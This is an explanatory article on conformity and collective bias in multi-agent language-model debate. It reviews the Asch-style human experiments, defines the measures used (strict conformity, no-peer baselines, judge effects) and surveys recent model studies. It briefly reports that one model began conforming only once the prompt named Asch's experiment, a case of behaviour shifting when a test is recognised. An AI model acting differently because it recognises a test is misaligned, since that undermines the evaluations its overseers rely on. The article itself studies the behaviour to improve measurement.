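# Collective bias in groups of language model agents: how the kind of task changes conformity

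## What collective bias means and how tasks differ

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. An agent is one running instance of such a model that gives answers or messages within a group. A group may contain copies of one model or different models, and developers use such groups to check answers and make joint decisions.

In what researchers call multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question alone, reads the other agents' answers and any reasons given, and then answers again. For example, five agents might be asked which Cambridge college is the oldest. Three answer Peterhouse, which is correct, and two answer King's College. After reading the other answers, one of the King's agents might switch to Peterhouse, which would be an improvement. But if the King's agents argued more fluently, two of the Peterhouse agents might switch instead,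 and a group that would have voted correctly before the debate would now vote wrongly, four to one. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same question to show the effect on a single model. The model answered Peterhouse when alone, but King's College after several scripted participants had all given that answer.

### Conformity, collective bias and groupthink

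The target agent is the agent under study, and its peers are the other agents, real or scripted, whose answers it sees. The target agent conforms when it changes its answer towards its peers' answer because it saw that answer. A model may also answer differently when asked again without seeing any peers' answers, so experimenters have to separate this ordinary variation from the effect of the group.

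Collective bias is a systematic lean in a group's outcome that is absent or weaker in the members' separate answers. It differs from conformity, which describes a single agent, and either can occur without the other. If four of the five agents name Peterhouse and the fifth switches from King's after reading their answers, the fifth has conformed, but the group's vote is the same as it would have been without the exchange.

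Collective bias can also arise without conformity. Suppose that each of five agents, asked alone, picks option A 60% of the time and option B otherwise. If they vote without seeing each other's answers, the majority will choose A in about 68% of votes. With 101 such agents, this rises to about 98%. This amplification is a good reason to vote when A is the correct answer, but when the choice is a matter of taste, a large group can turn a mild preference into a nearly uniform outcome. Interaction can create a bias that the individual agents lack. In some coordination games, agents repeatedly settle on one option although none of them favours it when alone.

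The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink. In *Group think*, he used it for the thinking of a close-knit group whose members seek agreement so strongly that they tend to stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His examples, according to an article in The Psychologist, include the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs landing and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. Janis was concerned with how a group deliberates. If members keep their doubts to themselves from the start, an observer may see no changes of mind to count.

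The evidence for Janis's account of groupthink is mixed. Simply Psychology, a teaching website, cites an analysis of the Challenger disaster that found several of his symptoms without the cohesiveness his model predicts. The term also applies only partly to language models. An experimenter can check whether a group of agents stopped weighing alternatives, but it is unclear what cohesion would mean among instances of a program.

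### The human experiments

Many experiments on conformity in language models adapt a design by the social psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) placed one unsuspecting student in a group of seven to nine people and coached all the others. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. On 12 of the 18 trials, the coached members all named the same wrong line. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous wrong majority accepted its answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of them never gave in. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and further opponents added little. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports that he told the coached members not to dispute the student's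 answers or feign surprise at them, so the pressure came almost entirely from the answers themselves.

Much later work quotes a lower figure, 32%. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* gives it as an average of 3.84 conforming answers in 12 trials, and Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, cite Asch's 1951 report for it. Both also give the rate when one ally in the group answered correctly, 5.5%. Asch's 1955 article, which covers coached and uncoached partners together, reports a somewhat smaller drop, of three quarters. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority reduced errors to 9%. These effects do not automatically carry over to language models. In 12 models, Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally with the same group label as the majority and the target agent barely changed conformity, which was 16.4% with the ally and 16.7%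 without.

Asch's basic result held up when Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line experiment in Bern. They found 33% errors, or 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. They also put political questions to the same people, and the share of "yes" replies was on average 38 percentage points higher among those who heard the group unanimously say "yes" than among those who heard it unanimously say "no". The line and opinion figures measure different things, although Franzen and Mader remark on how closely they correspond. The line figure counts wrong answers from people who would hardly ever err alone. The opinion figure adds together the effects of group pressure in opposite directions, and nobody answered the political questions without a group.

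People yield for different reasons. Some of Asch's students told him they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they had gone along so as not to spoil his results. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished informational influence, which leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which leads a person to conform to what others expect, for instance to win approval or escape ridicule. Researchers still use this distinction.

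To isolate normative influence, Deutsch and Gerard held the information constant. Students sat behind partitions and judged lines by pressing buttons, while lights on a panel showed them false answers from three supposed participants. Some students were also told that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The prize gave them no information about the lines, yet over 24 misleading trials these students made an average of 12.47 errors in the majority's direction, compared with 5.92 among students without this common goal. The comparison involves only 28 people, but seven of the 15 in the group condition mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others, and none of the other 13 did.

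Informational influence is clearest when people have little else to go on. *Conformity and Deviance* recounts Muzafer Sherif's 1935 experiments, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved, though the light was still and its movement was an illusion. Their estimates converged when they worked in groups, and they kept to the group's standard when they later judged alone, which suggests that they had come to believe it. Deutsch and Gerard hypothesised, without data, that people who doubt their own judgement should be more open to influence, but that doubting the others' judgement should make the others' answers less persuasive as evidence. On this view, a majority is weaker evidence than it seems when everyone finds the question equally obscure.

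Researchers can observe a language model's behaviour but not a wish for approval. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the social setting in the prompt and kept the options the same. Five of their six models conformed more when they were told that the vote would affect a later evaluation of the voter, which had no bearing on which option was better.

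How much a dissenter helps may also depend on the kind of question. Zhu and colleagues report that Allen and Levine (1969) found that dissent helped people resist a majority more on factual items than on opinion items. Levine, Saxe and Ranelli (1975) narrowed that claim in *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*. They found that a dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both visual and opinion items, but a dissenter whose answer was even more extreme than the majority's reduced it only on visual items. One reading is that any dissent gives people a reason to trust their own eyes, whereas on matters of opinion they want someone who shares their particular view.

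### Seven kinds of task

Zhu and colleagues call a question objective if someone can verify its answer as right or wrong, and they take their examples from mathematics, factual knowledge and the natural sciences. A bad outcome is easy to define for these questions. The group has done badly if its final answer is wrong but a plain vote over the members' separate answers would have been right. Moving towards the majority is not in itself a fault. Adopting a peer's answer is harmful when the agent goes from right to wrong and beneficial when it goes from wrong to right.

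Questions of preference or opinion have no correct answer. Bito and colleagues had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. An agent that is prompted to prefer the apple but votes for the banana has not made a mistake, and if the room just needs some fruit, agreement does no harm. Agreement becomes a problem when someone treats the outcome as a record of what the members would have said separately, as in a simulated opinion poll where a 60 to 40 split has become unanimous. Following the others can even be sensible. In another version of the vote, Bito and colleagues told the agents that their peers had already seen the room's wall colour and lighting, so the peers' opinions carried some evidence.

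Other tasks require agents to coordinate on an arbitrary choice. Suppose several agents must use the same name for a new file format, and any name will do. The goal is agreement, so the group fails if it never agrees or splits into camps. If the same name wins in almost every run even though the agents choose evenly when alone, the group has a collective bias, but the bias does no harm unless the options differ in value to somebody.

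Two other kinds of task are moral decisions and decisions about risk. Suppose a hospital must give its last ventilator either to the younger patient or to the one who arrived first. This choice is value-laden, meaning that it depends on moral, political or personal values and has no answer key. A group's verdict can still be judged without knowing the right answer. It is bad if the agents jointly endorse what each rejects alone, with no new argument to explain the change, or if it flips with the order in which they speak. Decisions about risk, such as how much of a pension fund to put into a volatile asset, can be judged more firmly if the trustees have set a limit on losses, because a group has failed if its discussion leads it to exceed that limit.

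In some tasks, each agent has only part of the evidence. For example, suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know the same two points in favour of supplier A, and each also knows a different point in favour of supplier B that the others don't. If the points weigh equally, each agent alone prefers A, but together they have four points for B and two for A, so B is the better choice. The group may still pick A if no agent mentions the point that only it knows. No agent has conformed in that case, because they all agreed from the start, and comparing the group's choice with their separate answers would not reveal the error. It is more useful to compare the group's choice with that of a single agent given all six points.

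Open-ended generation has many acceptable results, but collective bias can narrow their range. If five agents propose names for a science museum, the group may offer fewer distinct ideas than the agents would have produced separately, or it may offer variations on whichever idea came first. How much this matters depends on the stage of the work, since a group that needs a single name must eventually discard the others.

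In grading, agents judge work that already exists, for example by scoring an essay out of ten. Discussion harms a panel's grading if it moves the scores further from those of competent human markers or leads the panel to rank a weaker essay above a stronger one. Agreement within the panel is poor evidence that the grade is sound. If the first agent gives a nine and the other four copy it, the five matching scores reflect only one judgement, and a reader who treats them as independent will trust the grade too much.

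## How conformity is measured, with and without a correct answer

Most experiments on conformity in language models follow the same four steps. The target agent answers a question alone. The experimenter then shows it the answers of several peers, who usually follow a script and all name the same option. The agent answers again, and the experimenter compares its second answer with its first and with the peers' answer. Some experimenters remind the agent of its first answer when they ask again, while others ask as if for the first time.

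Zhu and colleagues summarise the comparison in two rates:

Level of conformity = items on which the agent gives the peers' answer ÷ all items tested

Level of resistance = items on which the agent keeps its own first answer ÷ all items tested

Suppose an agent answers 80 questions correctly when alone, and its peers then name a wrong option for each. The agent keeps its answer on 50 questions, switches to the peers' option on 24 and picks another wrong option on 6. Its level of conformity is 24 out of 80, or 30%, and its level of resistance is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The two rates add up to less than 100% because the other six answers count toward neither. Zhu and colleagues found a significant number of such answers on open-ended factual questions and on an object-counting task.

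When questions have a correct answer, Zhu and colleagues test only those that the model first answered correctly. A wrong first answer is hard to interpret because the model may have learned a false fact or made up an answer without any relevant knowledge.

### Why a count of changed answers is too high

In the example above, the agent changed 30 of its 80 answers, or 37.5%. That figure overstates its conformity, because six of the changes were not to the peers' answer. Some of the other 24 may also be ordinary variation that the peers did not cause.

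Published rates differ in how they treat these cases. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) defines the "conformity rate" as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, whichever wrong option the agent picks. By this formula, the agent in the example scores 37.5% instead of 30%. The paper also applies the formula when the peers answer wrongly for several rounds and then correctly in the final one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 91.2% in that setting, which means that it gave a wrong answer to about nine in ten of the questions it could answer alone, while its peers were giving the right one. Weng and colleagues plausibly attribute this to doubt that built up over the earlier rounds, but in the final round the model was moving away from its peers' answer.

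Zhu and colleagues checked whether the dialogue format alone might cause errors by having the scripted participants give randomly chosen answers, so that there was no majority to follow. Adding more of these participants did not substantially affect the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, whereas adding unanimous ones reduced it significantly. This is good evidence that agreement among the participants mattered, but it does not show how many answers the model would have changed if it had seen no other participants.

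### Asking again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured those changes directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, and complete data for 1,040 of these gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

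For each pair, the agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer. In the self-reflection condition, the prompt contained that first answer and a request to reconsider the question. The stance-only prompt also listed the other four agents' answers, and the full-reasoning prompt included both their answers and their reasoning.

The agents changed 36.98% of their answers without any peer information, 46.85% when they saw only their peers' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. In 1,342 of the 2,436 cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing only its peers' answers, it also changed its answer without peer information, though not always to the same option. Without the no-peer condition, a researcher might have attributed all 2,436 changes to the peers.

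Hao and colleagues therefore set aside the 1,923 pairs in which the agent changed its answer during self-reflection. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 pairs (29.3%), the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers, which they call strict conformity.

Subtracting the rate of change without peers from the rate with peers is simpler, but it can badly misstate the peers' influence. Here it would attribute about 10 percentage points to the peers. For Qwen3-Plus, a model from Alibaba, it would give a negative effect, because the model changed 74.07% of its answers without peers and only 47.83% with them. Yet among the pairs in which Qwen3-Plus had kept its answer without peers, it adopted a peer's answer about 39% of the time. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have steadied an otherwise very unstable model while drawing some of its answers towards the group.

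Strict conformity is still an imperfect measure because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another attempt, so some of the 960 adoptions may be due to chance. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, three times with an identical prompt. They ran the model at temperature 0, a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible, but 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed.

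We also can't infer much about ordinary questions from the figure of 36.98%. All five agents were copies of one model with the same prompt, so they disagreed only on questions where the model's answer was already unstable, and Hao and colleagues studied only those questions. The same procedure on GPQA-Diamond gave a no-peer rate of 39.24%. When they asked all 198 questions again, including those on which the agents had agreed, the model changed 16.7% of its answers if told to reconsider and 8.8% if told only to answer again.

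### Harmful and beneficial adoption

A single conformity rate combines all 960 adoptions, although 295 were harmful, 349 were beneficial, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The numbers of harmful and beneficial adoptions are close, but the agents had unequal opportunities to make each kind. In 891 of the 1,811 pairs in which an agent began with a wrong answer and kept it during self-reflection, none of its peers had the correct answer. In the other 920, at least one peer was right, and the agent adopted the correct answer in 349 (38%). Agents that began with a correct answer gave it up for a peer's wrong one in 295 of 1,466 cases (20%). Part of this gap arises because agents that began with a correct answer tended to have more peers who agreed with them. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for that, beneficial adoption was still 8.75 percentage points more common than harmful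 adoption.

They then tested the effect of correct peers more directly by choosing the four peers' answers themselves, using 250 questions that the target agent had answered wrongly both at first and during self-reflection. The target agent's accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The largest rise came with the second correct peer, which ended the wrong majority. An agent influenced this much by how many peers give an answer will become more or less accurate depending on whether those peers are right.

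The discussion improved the group's vote no more than self-reflection did. On the questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.17% after self-reflection and 45.87% after they read one another's reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% for the first answers. Compared with self-reflection, reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong majority votes but made 107 correct ones wrong. It also used 57% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. These results come from one round of exchange among copies of a single model, so a more varied group might do better.

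An experiment in which the peers are always wrong can't measure beneficial adoption. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, therefore tested how often 23 open-weight models kept a correct answer when their peers were unanimously wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when their peers were unanimously right. On MMLU, an older test with four options per question, the models kept correct answers 74.9% of the time on average and gave up wrong ones 59.6% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would score 100% on the first test and zero on the second, so the first test alone would make it look ideal.

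### Separating the peers from the text

The self-reflection prompt leaves out both the peers and the text that contains their answers, and this text might affect a model regardless of who wrote it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this with six small open-weight models on seven sets of questions. The models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers when the prompt asked them to double-check, and 19.7% when it instead contained six lines of neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully.

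Hu and Qu then inserted six lines that each stated the same wrong answer without saying who had given it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 57.4% when the lines attributed the answer to numbered people. They abandoned only 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist, so the effect depended partly on whether the stated answer was a real option.

An agent conforms when it changes its answer because it read its peers' answers, even if the same text without names would have had the same effect. But a researcher who claims that the agent deferred to a group needs to know how often the text alone changes the answer. Hu and Qu recommend that every test of conformity report four figures: the rate of change after a plain repeat of the question, the rate when the answer appears without a speaker, the rate when it is attributed to a speaker, and the difference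 the speaker makes.

Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that they did not include a neutral text of this kind. Instead, they looked at which option the models switched to when they abandoned an answer. On MMLU, 83.6% of switches were to the option the peers had named, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen at random among the three remaining options. This is strong evidence that the models were responding to the peers' answer, but it doesn't show whether it mattered that the answer came from peers.

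The table shows how four of these measures differ. Even on identical questions, they could produce different figures for the same model.

| Measure | First answers included | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Level of conformity (Zhu and colleagues) | Correct ones, or all of them on opinion questions | The agent gives the peers' answer |
| Conformity rate with wrong peers (Weng and colleagues) | Correct ones | The agent gives any wrong answer |
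| Strict conformity rate (Hao and colleagues) | Right or wrong ones that the agent kept when it saw no peers | The agent adopts the answer of any peer |
| Harmful revision rate (Hu and Qu) | Correct ones | The agent gives any wrong answer |

### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can measure levels of conformity and resistance without an answer key, because they compare the agent's second answer only with its first answer and with its peers' answers. Zhu and colleagues keep every item when they test opinions. But without a key, researchers cannot tell whether adopting the peers' answer was harmful or beneficial. If an agent switches from opposing a tax to supporting it, a researcher can record that it moved and that the group now agrees more. The researcher can also check whether the range of views has narrowed and, where human ratings exist, how far the agents' answers are from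 them. None of these measurements alone shows that the change was for the worse.

A change in a model's answers is easier to detect if the experimenter asks the same question many times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose words to complete ten sentences. In one sentence, a surgeon remained "______" throughout a long operation despite the chaos in the emergency room. Several words would fit, so the task has no single correct answer. Each model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked a particular word. If a model picked that word 15% of the time alone and 45% of the time with peers, the conformity shift would be 30 percentage points. The method compares two distributions, so a model's ordinary variation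 appears in both.

The size of the shift depended heavily on which word the peers chose. With ten peers, it averaged 49 points when the word appeared in at least 5% of the model's own completions. It was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far in meaning from its favourite.

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how much of the distance to a peer's answer the agent covers. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, uses this formula:

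Weight given to the peer = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (peer's estimate − first estimate)

Conformity can be measured as a weight, the fraction of the distance to a peer's estimate that an agent moves. If an agent puts the probability of a claim at 40%, sees a peer's estimate of 80% and moves to 60%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the agent did not move, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the peer's estimate. Dhayalkar tested eight open-weight models and found that some updates had negative weights, meaning the model moved away from its peer's estimate. Measuring only the level of conformity would record these cases simply as failures to conform.

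This formula is unreliable when the two estimates are close. If the agent starts at 50% and the peer says 52%, a chance rise of two points looks like complete adoption. An agent whose estimates tend to rise whenever it reconsiders will also appear to move toward peers with higher estimates and away from peers with lower ones. Researchers therefore need a no-peer condition here too.

A simple measure of agreement across a group is the share of pairs of agents that give the same answer. If five agents split three to two, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, and if all five give the same answer, all 10 pairs do. But agreement can rise without any influence, because agents that reconsider a question separately may all notice the same point they had overlooked. In larger groups, researchers can fit a curve showing how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion rises with the share of the group that holds it.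 To look for social pressure, they can compare named votes with anonymous ones.

Open-ended work needs other measures, because two agents rarely write exactly the same text. Researchers can estimate how many distinct ideas a group has produced, for instance with the Vendi score, which counts near-duplicates as little more than one idea. When agents grade essays, researchers can calculate how much their marks differ from those of human markers.

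Free-text answers make it harder to tell whether an agent has changed its position. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked agents to answer questions in one to three sentences and used a text classifier to estimate the probability that each answer supported a particular wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this probability averaged 14.2% when the agents answered a second time without peers and 32.6% when six peers had all made the wrong claim. The same method would work for opinions, since a classifier can estimate whether a text supports a peer's view without knowing whether the view is correct.

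Many researchers ask another language model to rate the answers. Guerra and colleagues found that such a judge may also react to the peers' messages. They had six models rate the same TruthfulQA answers with and without those messages. One judge tended to give higher ratings when it was shown messages from correct peers and lower ratings when the peers were wrong. Four did the opposite, and the sixth hardly reacted. If the judge reads the discussion, a change in ratings may therefore reflect the judge's reaction to the peers rather than a change in the answers.

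Hiding the discussion solves only part of the problem, because a judge without an answer key doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones very well. When Guerra and colleagues tested four of the judges without a key, the judges rated answers known to be correct 3.91 out of 5 on average and answers known to be wrong 2.32. When the judges were given the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Judges can't be given this help on questions of taste or morality, which have no correct answer.

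### What a fair comparison between tasks requires

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents conform more on matters of taste than on science questions. The taste questions have two options and the science questions have ten. The agent ignores its peers, but when asked again it switches to a different option at random 20% of the time. The peers always name an option the agent did not choose. With two options, every switch lands on the peers' option, so the agent appears to conform 20% of the time. With ten options, only one switch in nine does, so the apparent rate is about 2.2%. The researcher would measure nine times as much conformity on matters of taste, although the peers had no effect on either task.

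Models do not spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, so dividing the error rate by the number of those options does not reliably show how often a model would choose the peers' wrong answer without seeing them. In one test, Hao and colleagues presented the correct option to GPT-4o as its own previous answer, without saying that it was correct, and asked the question again. GPT-4o failed to give the correct answer in 15.6% of cases. In more than half of these failures, or 8.2% of all cases, it chose the option that wrong peers named in the other conditions, though it had not seen any peers. If its errors had been spread evenly on a ten-option question, it would have chosen that option less than 2% of the time. Hao and colleagues had picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily misled, so the 8.2% figure is probably unusually high.

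An agent can match its peers' answer by accident, so it is safer to measure how often this happens on each task with a no-peer condition. The researcher gives the agent the same instruction as in the peer condition, but without the peers' answers, and records how often it picks the option the peers would have named. The instruction needs to be the same because its wording can affect how often agents change their answers. Hao and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond that asking an agent to reconsider can produce almost twice as many changes as asking it to answer again.

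The tasks should also have the same number of options. An agent that abandons its first answer must switch to the peers' answer if there are only two options. With ten, it can also switch to one of the eight that neither it nor the peers chose, which lets the researcher see whether the peers moved it to their answer or only made it less confident in its own.

The agents' initial confidence should also match across the two kinds of question, since Zhu and colleagues found that models conform more when they are less confident in their first answers. If an agent is nearly certain about the science questions but evenly divided about the matters of taste, a difference in conformity may be due to confidence rather than the kind of question. Asking agents to rate their own confidence is not much help, because Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents gave an average rating of 99.45 out of 100 for correct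 answers and 97.20 for wrong ones. Researchers can learn more from how often a model gives the same answer over many attempts, or from the probability it assigns to each option.

Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of the correct answers on MMLU, but up to 57% on GPQA, where the models did much worse. Faced with four wrong peers, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU and 54.8% on GPQA, a gap of 32 points. Among answers that the models had kept against a single wrong peer, the rates fell to 14.7% and 34.4%, and the gap to about 20 points. The rates were bound to fall because this filter removes the answers that were easiest to dislodge, but the smaller gap suggests that part of the original difference came from how many of their correct answers the models really knew.

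A comparison between tasks should match the agent's confidence in its own answer, and the peers' answer should be about equally attractive to the agent on each task before it sees their responses. Otherwise, the peers' answer could be a close rival on one task and absurd on the other. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found shifts ranging from zero to 49 points on the same sentences, depending on the word the peers chose. Researchers also pick the peers' answer in different ways, so a comparison should use one method throughout. Hu and Qu used the wrong option that each model found most likely, and when they replaced it with a random wrong option, the rate without a speaker fell from 66.5% to 60.7%. Hussain and Nielbo used a fixed rule that spread the peers' answers evenly over the options.

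Finally, the experimenter should vary the order of the options, because models can favour an option for its position in the list. If a model tends to pick the first option when it is uncertain, and the peers' choice always comes first, this tendency will look like conformity. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used the same 100 random orders with and without peers, so any such preference affected both sets of answers equally. For a question with two options, presenting each order equally often in both conditions is enough.

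## Factual and reasoning questions: uncertainty and the source of the answer

When a question has a correct answer, other agents' answers are evidence about it, and an agent that ignored them would often do worse. How much it should shift toward their answers depends on how reliable those agents are and whether they reached their answers independently.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Each agent receives a private clue, or signal, that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. The target agent's signal points to A, but three peers, each with a separate signal, all answer B. Each signal for B multiplies the odds on B by 0.7/0.3, and the target agent's own signal divides them by the same amount:

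Odds on B = (0.7/0.3)³ ÷ (0.7/0.3) = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

B therefore has about an 84% chance of being correct, and the target agent should switch. But if the three peers are copies that all read the same signal, their answers count as one piece of evidence, which cancels the target agent's own signal and leaves B with a 50% chance of being correct.

Agents' answers can also lose their independence when the agents answer in turn. Suppose each peer sees the earlier answers and follows its own signal when the evidence is balanced. If the first two peers answer B, the third should answer B whatever its own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. Its answer gives the target agent no new evidence, so the odds on B are only 2.3 to 1. Economists call this an information cascade, and however many agents join it, their agreement depends only on the first two signals.

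An agent is biased towards its peers only to the extent that it gives their answers more weight than this kind of calculation justifies. Giving them too little weight is also an error.

### How much weight models give to advisers

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a very similar problem to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each trial, the model read one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two options and stated its confidence. In the medical scenario, the clue was a symptom and the advisers were other clinicians. The prompt stated how often the clues and the advisers were right.

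The researchers used the models' confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 means the models relied on a source exactly as much as its stated accuracy justified. The last column below shows how accurate the advisers would have had to be to justify the weight the models gave them.

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on the private clue | Weight on each adviser | Accuracy that would justify the adviser's weight |
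|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

In the investment and medical scenarios, the models gave their advisers too little weight. When the investment evidence favoured one option with a probability of 84%, as in the example above, the models always chose that option, but their average confidence was only 77.5%.

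The models gave the legal advisers too much weight (1.55), but the effect was small because an adviser who is right 55% of the time provides little evidence. Where the legal evidence justified 65% confidence, the models reported 68% on average. The excess weight was easier to see when the clue and the advisers cancelled out. In those cases, the models sided with their own clue in 40% of legal trials, compared with 54% of medical and 61% of investment trials.

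Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty leads models to rely too heavily on the group, in a way that resembles normative influence. But each level of accuracy had its own scenario, so something about the legal setting could have caused the difference. Measuring how heavily a model relies on the group also doesn't show why it does. The experiment is better evidence that these models can use advice roughly in proportion to its value when the prompt states how reliable everyone is.

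### Harder questions

With ordinary questions, an agent isn't told how accurate it and its peers are, so it has to judge this itself. It has more reason to defer when it is unsure, so conformity should increase as questions get harder.

Soffer and colleagues tested this with 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks tested perception (with a text version of Asch's line judgement), knowledge of science and other subjects, and multi-step deduction (with puzzles). Each model first answered a question alone. It then saw the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

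On average, the models adopted the peers' answer in 13.3% of cases. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in 40.8%, and without it the average would be about 10.8%. Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty for each model using the other 11 models' accuracy when answering alone. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks. The average rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.48, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that conformity was higher in subjects where a model was less accurate.

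More accurate models tended to conform less, but the correlation of −0.45 was not statistically significant with only 12 models. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the correlation strengthened to −0.66 and became significant.

Soffer and colleagues measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, counting only the questions it answered correctly alone. If the rate were calculated over all questions, a model that answered only 40 of 100 correctly alone could never have a rate above 40%. Several tasks had only 100 questions, however, so the rate for a weak model may be based on far fewer than 100 answers.

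Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, because they count as questions the model could answer. The models with up to 4 billion parameters chose the right line out of three 48% of the time. If such a model knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, it would know about 22% of the answers and guess another 26% correctly, so more than half of its correct answers would be luck. If the longer prompt made the model guess again, a third of those lucky answers would change to the peers' line. That would add about 18 percentage points of apparent conformity without any influence from the peers. Guessing may therefore explain part of the link between difficulty and conformity.

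The 13.3% figure also doesn't measure bias in the sense defined above. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and seven peers who are each right 70% of the time all give the other answer. If the peers are independent, the odds are about 20 to 1 that they are right. If they all share one signal, the odds are about 8 to 1 that the agent is right. The experimenters had made the peers always wrong, but the prompt didn't include this or any other information about the peers' accuracy or independence, so neither yielding nor holding firm was clearly irrational.

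Written reasoning halved the average rate, to 6.7%. The models may have become better at judging the answers, or merely less willing to accept them. Soffer and colleagues cite another experiment, by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in which written reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

### Conformity about what models see

Models that accept images allow a closer copy of Asch's experiment. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) used three visual tasks, one of which asked which of two lines matched a reference line. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models answered every question correctly when alone but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen them. The results fit psychologist Bibb Latané's social impact theory, which predicts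 more conformity when a group is larger, unanimous or more authoritative.

Soffer and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that difficulty mattered more than model size. Larger models resisted group pressure better on simple images, but they were as vulnerable as small ones near the limit of what they could see reliably. *Trust the eye or the crowd* extends the test from simple perception to charts and mathematics. It reports that models such as GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5V often abandoned correct visual evidence for the group's wrong answer.

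Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain Bellina and colleagues' result, because the agents were always right when they answered alone. But a model can be right every time and still be much less certain about some images than others, so these findings are compatible with informational influence.

Some models almost never conform on tasks of this kind. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B adopted a unanimous wrong answer to an Asch-style perceptual question in less than 1% of trials. Telling them that this was Asch's experiment made no difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also ignored the majority, but it began to conform once the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that it was reproducing a result from its training data.

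By contrast, five of Soffer and colleagues' models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more than 32% of the time on the line task. The prompt showed the lines as rows of equals signs, which the smaller models often misjudged even when alone. It also described the task as a study of line length, so some models might have recognised the experiment. Either difference could explain the gap, and a conformity rate from a famous experiment is weak evidence of how a model would respond to its peers in ordinary work.

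### When some peers are right

If agents treat answers as evidence, each correct peer should make them less likely to follow a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the seven wrong peers with correct ones, without group labels. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell from 7.1% with no correct peer to 6.0% with one, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three.

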